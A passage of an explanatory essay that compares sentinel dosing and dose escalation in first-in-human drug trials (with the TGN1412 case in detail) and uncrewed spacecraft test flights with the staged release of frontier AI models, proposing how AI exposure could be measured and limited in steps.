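# Sentinel dosing and uncrewed test flights as models for releasing frontier AI in stages

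## Drug trials, test flights and AI releases: the three practices compared

Staged release means giving people access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model in steps, with a decision between steps. Developers use it mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two older industries also work in steps. Drug companies test a new compound at a low dose on a handful of people before giving it to thousands of patients, and space agencies usually launch a new vehicle without a crew before astronauts fly in it.

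The stages control exposure, meaning how much contact a drug, vehicle or model has with people or systems it could harm. The three industries increase exposure in different ways, and their stages correspond only roughly.

### A new drug

Researchers first test a new drug on cells and animals. A drug aimed at a human protein may do nothing in a species whose version of that protein differs, in which case the animal staying healthy is not evidence that the drug is safe. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers early trials in the European Union, discourages studies of biological drugs in such species because the results can mislead.

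The next stage is the first-in-human trial, often in healthy volunteers. It traditionally begins with single ascending doses. Each member of a small cohort, a group exposed at the same level and reviewed together, takes one low dose. If the researchers find no reason in the results to stop, another cohort takes one higher dose. Raising exposure in planned steps, each conditional on the results of the last, is called dose escalation. Within a cohort, researchers normally dose one person, the sentinel subject, before the rest. The wait before the decision on the next exposure is called the observation interval. The trial's written plan also contains stopping rules, which are conditions the company sets in advance for halting exposure.

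In the next stage, multiple ascending doses, volunteers take the drug repeatedly so that it can build up in the body. The European Medicines Agency generally expects the single-dose stage to have already covered the blood levels that repeated dosing will produce, so researchers have seen people tolerate the concentration and only its duration is new. Companies increasingly run both stages under one plan, which must state in advance what results will permit the move from single doses to repeated ones.

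The trials then grow through numbered phases, which Anbil and Khot (2026) summarise in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*. Phase 1, which includes the rising-dose studies, tests safety in small groups. Phase 2 tests the drug's effectiveness and side effects in hundreds of people. Phase 3 compares it with existing treatment on a larger scale. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug, and after approval phase 4 monitors thousands of users. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an undated essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, gives average durations of 1.6 years for phase 1, 2.9 for phase 2 and 3.8 for phase 3, after about 31 months of laboratory and animal work.

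### A crewed spacecraft

Engineers begin on the ground, where they fire engines on test stands, run the flight software against simulators, and shake, heat and chill the capsule. They also drop the capsule under its parachutes. Next, they run abort tests, in which the escape system has to pull an empty capsule clear of its rocket, from the launch pad or during the climb. The builder then makes an uncrewed test flight, in which a vehicle designed to carry people flies with nobody aboard and follows the real mission as closely as it can from launch to landing. If reviewers accept the results, a small crew of professional astronauts makes a crewed test flight. Routine service starts only after certification. NASA, the US space agency, uses the term human rating for its certification that a space system is fit to carry people on defined missions. The order of tests can vary, and a builder may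 run an abort test after the uncrewed flight.

NASA also requires a company that wants to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station to show that its design has at most a 1 in 270 (0.37%) risk of losing the crew, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). Engineers calculate that risk from a model of how the vehicle could fail, because these craft have flown too few times to calculate it from accident counts.

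Private passengers travel under much looser rules. Until January 1, 2028, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, may not propose regulations for the safety of people on board, except in response to a serious injury or a dangerous event in flight. Operators must instead tell passengers in writing about the risks and that the government has not certified the vehicle. The careful sequence of test flights therefore comes more from engineering custom and the demands of one customer, NASA, than from any general law. Drug companies, by contrast, need permission to run each trial and to sell the drug.

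### An AI model

AI developers have a recognisable set of steps but no fixed sequence. While a model is still in training or early testing, the developer can keep it in a sandbox, a computing environment with little or no connection to anything outside it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into sandboxed research, internal deployment and external deployment.

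Internal use means that the developer's own staff and systems use the model before any outside release. This is already real exposure, because employees rely on the model's work and the model may have access to the company's code and computers. Outside testers, such as specialist firms or government institutes, may examine the model at about the same time. Trusted access comes next and is limited to vetted organisations or people. With general access, anyone can sign up to use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch how people use it, restrict it or switch it off.

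A developer can also publish a model's parameters (known as open weights) for anyone to download, copy and alter, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

| | New drug | Crewed spacecraft | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exposed | Cell and animal studies | Ground tests, abort tests, uncrewed test flight | Sandbox tests |
| First people exposed | Single, then repeated rising doses | Crewed test flight | Internal use |
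| Larger chosen groups | Phase 2 and 3 trials | None | Outside testers, trusted access |
| Who decides on wide use | Medicines regulator | NASA, for its own astronauts | Usually the developer |
| Wide or routine use | Sale, with surveillance | Regular missions | General access |
| Beyond recall | None | None | Open weights |

AI developers can skip release stages, combine them or stop partway. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites this variety of release strategies, along with uncertainty about downstream effects, as a reason why decisions to deploy frontier models are hard. Drug regulators know roughly what a phase 2 trial is, but a "limited release" of an AI model could mean access for fifty security researchers or a million paying subscribers.

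### Two meanings of "staged release"

The meaning of "staged release" has changed. In 2019, OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, releasing less powerful versions before the full one and looking for problems between releases. Anyone could download each version as soon as it appeared, so the audience was unlimited from the start and only the model grew.

Most discussion of staged release now concerns models that stay behind an API, where the number of users grows while the model stays much the same. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the practice as release to trusted parties in stages, for instance through private trials or pilot projects, by a developer prepared to withhold the model if the risk looks too high. The term has no precise definition, and can mean admitting a few users first or admitting everyone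 but holding back fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own data.

The difference affects what a developer can learn. A small version of a model shows how the large version will behave only to the extent that the two are alike, so testing it will miss any ability that appears only at full size. Letting a few people use the finished model avoids that problem, but only works while the developer keeps control of the weights. A developer who plans to publish the weights can still offer the model through an API first, but can no longer widen access in stages after publication.

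The value of staging also depends on the model and its developer. A slow rollout protects against little if the model barely improves on what the public already has, or if tests before release are so good that early users find no new problems. Staging helps most when the model is much more capable than existing ones and its developer's tests are patchy.

### Why small exposures come first

In all three practices, people find out what a product will do by first exposing very little to it, which limits the possible harm. They then use the result to decide whether a larger exposure is safe. The European Medicines Agency describes the planning of a drug's studies as an attempt to reduce uncertainty "step-by-step".

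Drug trials and test flights limit the first exposure in opposite ways. A drug trial starts by giving a person a tiny dose. A launch can't be scaled down like a dose, so test flights start with the whole mission and no crew. Once a crew does board, its members face the full hazard, and the only way left to limit exposure is to keep the crew small.

A trial's size limits which harms it can detect. Suppose a harm strikes each exposed person independently with probability p. The chance that all of n people escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers the harm, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If none of eight people suffers it, the exact calculation excludes only rates above 31%. Early cohorts can therefore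 catch common or violent harms, but detecting rare ones requires large trials and surveillance after approval.

Spacecraft fare much worse by this measure. Supporting NASA's figure of 1 in 270 by counting safe flights would take about 810 of them in a row, more than any programme can pay for. Engineers therefore also record temperatures, loads and valve timings throughout each flight, compare them with predictions, and correct their model of the vehicle where it was wrong. Drug researchers similarly measure drug levels in the blood of volunteers who feel well. In both fields, a small exposure is worthwhile largely because engineers and researchers measure so much during it.

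### Borrowing from medicine and aviation

Hospitals have taken the idea furthest. In *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2025, Jacqueline You and colleagues proposed introducing AI tools into hospitals in four phases modeled on those of drug trials. As Anbil and Khot describe them, phase 1 tests safety away from patients. The team runs the tool on old records, or in "silent mode", where neither clinicians nor patients see its predictions. A language model might read past notes and pick out patients who would have qualified for a trial. Phase 2 tests efficacy on live hospital data, with the output still hidden from most or all staff while the team checks its accuracy. One such system predicted which emergency patients the hospital would admit. In phase 3, hospitals use the tool in several settings and compare it with current care, as Stanford and Mass General Brigham did with software that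 drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In phase 4, they continue to monitor the tool and can withdraw it if its performance drifts.

Although silent mode is described in medical terms, it is more like an uncrewed test flight than a first dose, because the whole system runs under real conditions and nobody depends on the result. It suits a tool with one narrow output that staff can later check against what happened. The outputs of a general-purpose model that writes code and answers questions for strangers are harder to check this way.

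*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* has a similar staged plan, with an explicit decision to expand, revise or stop. Expansion depends on evidence that the hospital specified beforehand. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports a call for a national data network to study medical AI, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel program. That program monitors the safety of drugs already on the market and, despite its name, is unrelated to sentinel dosing.

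Proposals for frontier models have mostly borrowed regulatory approval and certification from other industries. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wants an FDA-style approval system, according to Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). *Certified Safe* (2024) models its proposal on the FAA's approval of aircraft designs and suggests deployment categories, so that a model used only by trusted employees might face fewer rules on bias than one released to the public. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI regulation with aviation, where the probability that flight-control software fails must be no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) draws on other industries' safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk,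 and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

Few people, if any, have proposed sentinel dosing or uncrewed test flights by name as a pattern for releasing AI. The fullest explicit comparison is probably *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, though it includes neither practice. It compares drug and AI development stage by stage and finds no AI equivalent of controlled clinical trials. The essay proposes large-scale testing to fill that gap, and applies the rule of three to misuse. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups with $1 million each could draw a dangerous ability out of a model, a developer would need about 3,000 such attempts, all of them failures, which would cost about $3 billion.

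*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It resembles the observation interval in a drug trial, except that no one has been given the drug.

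## Choosing the first dose, and what a dose of AI would be

Researchers can choose a drug's first human dose by working down from the highest dose that left animals unharmed, or by working up from the lowest dose likely to have any effect in a person. The two methods sometimes give nearly the same dose. For TGN1412, an antibody that put six healthy men in intensive care in London in 2006, the doses differed more than a thousandfold, and the company used the method based on animal data.

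### From animal studies to a starting dose

The first method begins with the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose that caused no harm in animal studies. For this purpose, RAPS's *Risk Management Principles for Devices and Pharmaceuticals* describes an adverse effect as one that would be unacceptable if the first human dose caused it, so animals at the NOAEL may still respond strongly to the drug.

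Researchers then convert the NOAEL to a human equivalent dose, usually by scaling it to body surface area, because small animals tend to tolerate more drug per kilogram than people. They divide that dose by a safety factor, normally at least ten, in case people are more sensitive than the animals.

*Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the oligomer modulator anle138b* reports a trial of an experimental compound that had worked in a mouse model of Parkinson's disease. The researchers calculated the first dose in a typical way. Rats had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 6.2, the standard US conversion factor for rats, gives a human equivalent of 8.1 mg/kg. A safety factor of ten reduces this to 0.8 mg/kg, or about 50 mg for a person weighing 60 kg. Monkeys had tolerated 125 mg/kg, equivalent to 40.3 mg/kg in a person, but the researchers used the rat figure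 because rats were the more sensitive species.

The dose an animal receives can be a poor guide to its exposure to the drug. In the anle138b studies, male monkeys received two and a half times as much per kilogram as male rats, yet their blood's total exposure over time was almost 40% lower. The European Medicines Agency therefore considers expected exposure more relevant than relative dose, and wants companies to compare the blood levels they expect in people with the levels at which animals showed effects.

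The second method starts from what the drug does. Researchers estimate the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have a measurable effect in a person. They base this estimate on tests on human cells, measurements of how tightly the drug binds to its target, and the doses at which animals respond.

Under the European guideline, companies should work out both figures and use the evidence to decide which should guide the choice of first dose. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose expected to be pharmacologically active. A company should consider a wider safety margin if the drug is of a new kind, if its effects last or cannot be reversed, if a small increase in dose could greatly increase the response, or if the test animals may not respond as people would. Patients are a partial exception, because a dose far too low to help may be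 inappropriate for someone seriously ill.

The company must also set a maximum exposure for each part of the trial in advance, and needs approval for an amended plan before exceeding it. For healthy volunteers, the maximum should generally stay within the range where the drug has its intended effects. Once a dose blocks or activates the target completely, a larger one can add risk but no further benefit. If researchers cannot measure exposure adequately, they may cap the dose instead.

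### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 activates T cells by binding to CD28, a receptor on their surface. T cells are white blood cells that help direct immune responses. The drug's developer, the German company TeGenero, expected it to act mainly on regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and hoped to use it to treat autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks (Attarwala, *TGN1412*, 2010).

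Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the volunteers in hospital, describe the drug's first human trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. It took place on March 13, 2006, with eight healthy men, in a unit that the research company Parexel leased at Northwick Park Hospital. Starting at 8 a.m., staff infused the men ten minutes apart, and each infusion lasted three to six minutes. Six men received 0.1 mg/kg of the drug, about 7 to 9 mg each, and two received saline. The earliest headache began 50 minutes after infusion, so ten minutes was too short to learn anything from one man before dosing the next.

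All six men on the drug fell ill within 90 minutes. They had headaches, back pain, nausea and diarrhoea, then high fevers, and after about four hours their blood pressure dropped. An outside laboratory analysed their blood samples eight hours after infusion, so the staff did not have the results as the men's illness developed. After 12 hours one man could not get enough oxygen even with a mask, and doctors put him on a ventilator. The other five entered intensive care four hours later.

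The men had a cytokine storm, a massive release of the proteins that immune cells use to trigger inflammation. Their lungs and kidneys began to fail and their blood did not clot properly. All six needed dialysis and two needed ventilators. They spent between 4 and 21 days in intensive care, and all survived. *Sentinel Dosing* (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2025) reports that two years later all six had memory difficulties, three had depression, and one had lost parts of his fingers to gangrene.

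### A hundredfold overdose

In the presentation *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, Sims, a member of an industry taskforce on early trials, compared the dose the men received with the dose each method would have given.

| Basis for the dose | mg/kg |
|---|---|
| Highest dose without harm in monkeys (NOAEL) | 50 |
| Human equivalent | 16 |
| Human equivalent divided by the usual safety factor of 10 | 1.6 |
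| Dose the volunteers received | 0.1 |
| Dose expected to make human T cells multiply | about 0.003 |
| Dose expected to occupy 10% of the drug's receptors | about 0.001 |

TeGenero had been more cautious than the usual rule required. It divided the human equivalent dose by 160 instead of 10, so the men received one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. But this was still about 100 times the lower MABEL estimate. To reach that estimate from the monkey data, the company would have needed a safety factor of 16,000, and those data gave it no reason to choose one that large.

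The share of receptors that a drug occupies is C/(C + K), where C is the concentration of unbound drug and K is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied. For TGN1412, K was 1.88 nanomolar (nM). A 7 mg dose in 2.5 litres of blood plasma gives 18.7 nM, of which about 17.8 nM stays unbound, so the drug occupies 17.8/(17.8 + 1.88), or about 90%, of the receptors. Sims points out that 90% may suit a drug that blocks a receptor, but a first dose occupying less than 10% may be more appropriate for one that switches CD28 on.

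The other estimate came from a laboratory experiment in which human T cells began to multiply at 0.1 micrograms of antibody per millilitre. Reaching that concentration in a man's plasma takes about 0.25 mg, or roughly 0.003 mg/kg. This figure is less certain because the experiment used the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived, and nobody knew how the two compared in strength.

It took years to understand why the monkey tests were misleading. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* compared the CD28 receptor in 25 monkeys with the human one and found that the part outside the cell was identical. The antibody bound to human and monkey T cells about equally well, but the monkey cells did not produce the calcium signal that activation normally causes. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* traces the human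 reaction to effector memory T cells, which lack CD28 in these monkeys. Testing more monkeys or giving them higher doses would therefore not have helped.

Simple tests on human blood could miss the danger too. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells* reports that T cells respond to the drug only after recent contact with other cells in the body's tissues, so those circulating in the blood do not react. After the trial, researchers did reproduce the cytokine release in human white blood cells by fixing the antibody in place instead of leaving it loose in solution, according to *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*.

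### Was the harm predictable?

The UK medicines regulator found no errors in how the drug was made, diluted or administered, and called the reaction "unpredictable". TeGenero likewise spoke of "unpredicted side effects", according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*. A government-appointed expert group concluded that the drug caused the harm by acting on its intended target. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* quotes the group's warning of an "inherent hazard" in drugs whose action is specific to one species, because they have weaker effects in other animals.

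Bonate and colleagues write that most experts reject the word "unpredictable" and regard the case as a likely overdose by a company that did not understand its own safety data. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) shows that, before the trial, a letter on TeGenero's notepaper to the ethics committee mentioned the risk of a cytokine storm and rated it "low". The working party suspected that the root cause was a failure to ask why a drug whose receptor sits on most T cells would act only on the regulatory ones. It recommended that every first trial in humans include a quantitative justification of the starting dose and an assessment of its uncertainty.

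The critics have the better case on the dose. In 2006 nobody knew that the monkeys' memory cells lacked CD28, so it was hard to foresee that the animal tests would fail to reveal the danger. But the T-cell experiment was published in 2003, and the receptor calculation did not depend on the animal results. Anyone who did the calculation would have seen that the first dose would occupy nearly all of the drug's target in a person, and could have predicted a powerful effect, though not the exact illness.

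The antibody has since returned to trials as TAB08. It passed an early trial in 2013 without adverse effects, according to BioCentury's *CD28 superagonist TGN1412 returns to the clinic as TAB08* (2015).

### Starting too low

After the accident, drug developers increasingly used the MABEL for drugs that stimulate the immune system, and some now complain that it makes first doses needlessly small. *FIH dose selection beyond MABEL* (Matsumoto, 2026) says that highly conservative starting doses have prolonged dose escalation and given people too little drug to help them. Starting 100 times too low adds about five cohorts if researchers triple the dose each time. In trials with healthy volunteers, the added cohorts mostly just take time, but a cancer patient in one of them may spend weeks on a useless dose.

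The MABEL also depends heavily on what researchers count as an effect. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* used several laboratory tests to find the dose that would produce 20% of the drug's maximum effect. The results ranged from 57 to 441,728 nanograms per kilogram, and the researchers based the starting dose on the most sensitive test. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* used a threshold of 10% for a different drug. The MABEL was 4.9 nanograms per kilogram and the dose based on the NOAEL was 3.2, so the researchers chose a starting dose of 3.

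In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Quantitative Systems Pharmacology (QSP)-Based Dose Selection for Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level*, on estimating the MABEL with computer models of how a drug acts in the body. The FDA presents it as part of a move away from using animal toxicology to choose first doses. *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that companies asked in response how to choose and justify the threshold for a "minimal" effect and when they may start above the MABEL. An industry group also objected that when a drug is the first of its kind, there are no earlier human data to check such a model against.

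Even so, *Immunocytokines in cancer* recommends basing first doses of potent immune-stimulating drugs mainly on the MABEL, combined with any available animal data.

### What a dose of AI consists of

For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of a dose is a list of settings that each change how much the model can affect people or systems.

| Dimension | Low dose | High dose | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
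| Number of users | Ten employees | Anyone who signs up | People who actually used the model |
| Kinds of user | Trained staff | Anonymous strangers | Who used it and for what |
| Permissions and tools | Text replies only | Running code, sending email, spending money | Actions taken with each tool |
| Length of unsupervised work | A person approves every step | Days without review | Longest run between human checks |
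| Volume of use | A few tasks a day | Millions of tasks a day | Tasks completed |
| Safeguards removed | All filters and monitoring on | All off | Requests that got through because a safeguard was off |

The number of users in a limited release corresponds to the size of the cohort in a drug trial, which is separate from the dose. The TGN1412 trial was small, but each man given the drug received enough to occupy about 90% of its target receptors. Similarly, a developer that gives a new model full control of the servers at 50 companies combines a small cohort with a large dose. The number of users still belongs on the list, because an AI model can harm people who never chose to use it, and more users usually means more emails, code and decisions reaching those people.

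When a dose is described by a list instead of a single number, one release is clearly larger than another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Releasing a model to 50 security researchers with its safeguards off is neither clearly larger nor clearly smaller than releasing it to a million subscribers with them on, so moving from one to the other is not simply a step up or down.

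Drug trials have a milder version of this problem, since the amount, frequency, duration and route of dosing can all vary. Researchers can often compare schedules by measuring the drug in the blood. AI has no common measure like this, because different harms depend on different settings. The risk of someone using a model for fraud depends largely on who the users are and which safeguards are on. The risk of a model deleting a company's database depends more on its permissions and on how long it works between checks. Halving the number of users therefore does not make up for doubling the hours of unsupervised work.

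For the same reason, a successful stage is evidence only about the settings it used. A month of trouble-free use by employees is little evidence of what anonymous strangers will ask for. If nobody used the email tool during a trial, the trial provides no evidence that the tool is safe, even if every participant had permission to use it. Permission is like a nominal dose. The European Medicines Agency judges a dose by the exposure it produces, and the developer should likewise judge a stage by what people and the model actually did.

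The effects of different settings can also multiply. Suppose 100 users each give a model 10 tasks a day, and one task in 100 involves an action nobody can undo. That makes 10 irreversible actions a day. If the developer then admits ten times as many users, each user sets twice as many tasks, and wider permissions make irreversible actions five times as common, the dose rises a hundredfold, to 1,000 irreversible actions a day, even though each change may look moderate by itself.

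A preset maximum therefore has to cover every dimension and some combinations of dimensions. While the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can enforce many of these limits automatically, for example by capping the number of tasks or refusing access to a tool. The limits should apply from the start of internal use.

### Sizing the first exposure

A developer is in effect reasoning from the NOAEL when it argues that a limited release must be safe because its tests found no harm. If a model completes 500 realistic test tasks without a serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the true failure rate is below about 0.6%. In a first release that handles 10,000 tasks a day, that still allows for up to 60 serious failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests were capable of revealing the failure, whereas the monkey studies of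 TGN1412 could not reveal the harm the drug later did to people.

The alternative is to start with the smallest real effect the model could have. Sims gives the equivalent advice for drugs: "Better to start with the lowest dose you think is active". For a model that writes software, the smallest useful effect might be one change to a real program, which an employee reads before accepting and can reverse afterwards. A first exposure based on that effect might let ten employees give the model short tasks, without giving it access to live systems. The developer would set those limits according to what the model can do, and would keep them even if every earlier test had gone well.

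Such a start can be too cautious, just as a first drug dose can. If an older model could do the tasks just as well, the developer learns little about the new one. The first exposure has to be large enough to produce a measurable effect. Choosing that effect takes judgement, and when several are plausible, the safest choice is the one that appears at the lowest dose, as in the glioma calculation.

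Some harms are hard to limit with a low dose. If a model can explain how to make a dangerous weapon, a single text conversation with the wrong person may be enough, even if the model has no tools and only one user. The developer can reduce this risk only by choosing the first users carefully and keeping the safeguards on, not by cutting permissions or working time.

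## Sentinel subjects: exposing a few first and waiting

Drug trials use sentinel subjects because even a carefully chosen first dose can be wrong. The European Medicines Agency expects a sentinel subject in every single-dose and repeated-dose cohort of an early trial, including cohorts that follow a safe first cohort.

### The procedure

The agency's guideline describes the following steps:

1. One subject receives the drug. If the trial uses a placebo, a second subject receives that at the same time.
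2. The researchers watch both for a period that depends on how the drug moves through the body, how it acts and how uncertain they are about it.
3. They review all the data on these first subjects and check them against the stopping rules.
4. If no rule applies, they dose the rest of the cohort.

During the wait, researchers test for the effects they expect from the drug's known action. They also check heart rhythm, breathing, blood chemistry and other general signs, in case the drug has effects nobody expected.

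The waiting time varies widely. *First‐In‐Human Study to Assess the Pharmacokinetics and Safety of DS‐6016a* describes a 24-hour wait after a single injection. *TRUE-1*, a trial of a snakebite treatment in Kenya, lengthened the wait from 24 hours in one cohort to 72 hours in later ones. In *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of fosmanogepix IV to oral switch*, the first two people in a cohort completed seven days of dosing before the other six started.

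Esen, Fischer-Herr and colleagues (2024), in *First-in-Human Phase I Trial to Assess the Safety and Immunogenicity*, used a more gradual schedule. They tested a COVID-19 booster, made from a weakened virus of sheep and goats, in five cohorts of 12 healthy adults. Each cohort began with one person, who stayed at the study centre for at least four hours and then reported by telephone until 48 hours had passed. Staff next vaccinated two people at least four hours apart, and then four more. After another 48 hours they vaccinated the last five, at least 30 minutes apart. After the last person's seven days of follow-up, an independent committee reviewed the whole cohort and advised whether to raise the dose. The researchers reported no serious adverse events. Most of the side effects they had asked about, such as sore arms and tiredness, occurred within two days of vaccination, so a 48-hour wait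 was long enough to show them.

*Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications* (Schultz-Heienbrok, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "staggering" for the spacing of doses after the sentinel. Some trials stagger doses so that dosing can stop partway through a cohort, and others only so that staff can cope if several people fall ill at once.

Dosing people in groups of 1, 2, 4 and 5 protects them mainly from common harms. Suppose each person has probability p of being harmed, any harm appears before the next group is dosed, and the trial stops as soon as anyone is harmed. The expected number of people harmed is then p + 2p(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p)³ + 5p(1 − p)⁷. Each term is the expected number of cases in one group, multiplied by the chance that no one in an earlier group was harmed.

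| Chance of harm per person | Expected cases, all 12 dosed at once | Expected cases, groups of 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 1 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.120 | 0.115 |

TGN1412 belongs in the top row. It made all six men who received it ill within 90 minutes, so dosing one man first and waiting two hours would have spared the other five. This schedule makes almost no difference for a harm that affects one person in a hundred.

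### What an uneventful first exposure rules out

If a harm affects each person with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one case among n people is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a harm that affects 10% of people, that chance is 10% with one sentinel and about 47% with six people. For a harm that affects 1% of people, it is about 6% with six people and still only about 45% with 60.

The rule of three's limit of 3/n comes from the same formula. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

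*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation only for samples larger than 30. For smaller samples, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 39% for six people and 95% for one. By this standard, one sentinel staying well rules out only harms that would affect more than 95% of people.

The 3 in the rule comes from choosing 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose another level, which can matter in a small early study. At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n, and at 80% it is about 1.6/n.

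These limits mean little if nobody would have noticed the harm. When a study records no cases of harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long.

### The dispute over routine sentinels

Bonate and colleagues, writing for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, argue that these odds give researchers a false sense of security. They cite a Pfizer clinic where 11,028 healthy people took experimental drugs and 11 had a serious adverse event related to the drug, a rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, a single sentinel would reveal the harm in about one trial in a thousand. They also object that routine sentinels add delay and cost, and would prefer to see more effort put into choosing the dose and understanding the drug beforehand.

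They propose deciding drug by drug whether to use sentinels. Sentinels would make sense when a drug has a new mechanism, when its effects rise steeply with dose, when it binds permanently to its target, or when the human body breaks it down into substances that the test animals do not produce. They would be less useful for a compound that the body converts into an already approved drug.

The European guideline allows companies to depart from using sentinels "on a risk-proportionate basis" if they give a clear scientific reason, although Bonate and colleagues say it leaves no flexibility. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the default. The European agency expects a sentinel unless the company justifies omitting it, while Bonate and colleagues want one used only when the risks of the particular drug justify it.

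National regulators have applied the guideline differently. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 2018 meeting of regulators, companies and trial units. The UK regulator let companies omit sentinels if they had a suitable reason, while the German regulator regularly objected when sentinels were missing. The organisers also asked whether repeated-dose cohorts need sentinels when single-dose cohorts have already covered the same doses. Of 68 respondents, 19% said yes, 16% said no and 65% said it depends. When the repeated doses would go higher than any single dose tested, 74% of 46 respondents said yes.

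*Sentinel dosing: A proposed algorithm* (Heuberger and colleagues, 2025) presents a decision tree intended to make these decisions more consistent. Researchers and regulators can use it to decide which cohorts need a sentinel, based on the trial's design, the drug's properties, and the results of earlier animal and human studies. Three Dutch trial units have used it since 2024 for trials they submit to one ethics committee.

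Hinder and Sinha (2025), in *Letter to the editor of the Brit J Clin Pharmacol*, welcomed the algorithm and suggested two additions. The first is whether a drug blocks or stimulates its target, because the maximum effect of a blocking drug is more predictable and its risk may be easier to judge. The second is whether humans make breakdown products that other species don't and that build up to harmful levels under repeated dosing, which a single dose would not reveal.

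Other critics think one sentinel is too few. In *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, Bird, Bailey and colleagues examined a French trial in which a volunteer died in 2016 after repeated doses. Only the lowest-dose cohort in that trial had a sentinel pair. They argue that if people differ widely in susceptibility, researchers may need several pairs in some or all cohorts, each at least 24 hours apart.

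Bonate and colleagues are right that a healthy sentinel is weak evidence of safety. But their figure of 0.1% is an average across many drugs, most of which seriously harmed nobody, and sentinels are useful mainly against the occasional drug that harms nearly everyone. For a new kind of drug, that protection is well worth a day's delay. Skipping the sentinel is much easier to justify when the drug is closely related to one that many people have already taken.

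### What counts as one subject in an AI release

The unit of exposure in a drug trial is one person, but an AI release has several possible units, and the right one depends on how far a failure can spread.

| Unit | Harm it can reveal | Main weakness as a sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Session (one conversation or task) | A dangerous answer or a wrong action | Too short for harms that build up |
| User | Growing reliance on bad advice | May share accounts and files with others |
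| Organisation | Damage to shared code, data or accounts | One failure can affect many people |
| Agent (a running copy of the model that uses tools) | Errors that accumulate over long work | Copies with the same instructions tend to fail alike |

A developer has to be able to expose a sentinel, and cut it off, separately from everyone else. An employee whose agent can edit code used by the entire company can't be a sentinel, because a bad edit reaches everyone at once. The smallest sentinel is then the whole company, though the developer could create a smaller one by giving a single team its own copy of the code and data.

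A second team could do similar work with the previous model, as a rough equivalent of a placebo. Software projects have failures with or without a new model, just as people in drug trials fall ill for unrelated reasons. Four of the 34 serious adverse events at the Pfizer clinic occurred while the person was taking a placebo. One pair of teams is too small a sample to measure a difference in failure rates, but it can show whether an odd event also happens with the old model.

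The review should combine targeted and general checks, as it does in medicine. The developer might search the logs for failures that earlier tests suggested, and have someone read a random sample of ordinary sessions for problems nobody thought to search for.

### Why 3,000 sessions may count as 275

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but sessions by the same person are not, because people tend to bring similar tasks, write similar instructions and use the same files. If a model handles someone's first 20 spreadsheets well, the 21st adds little information.

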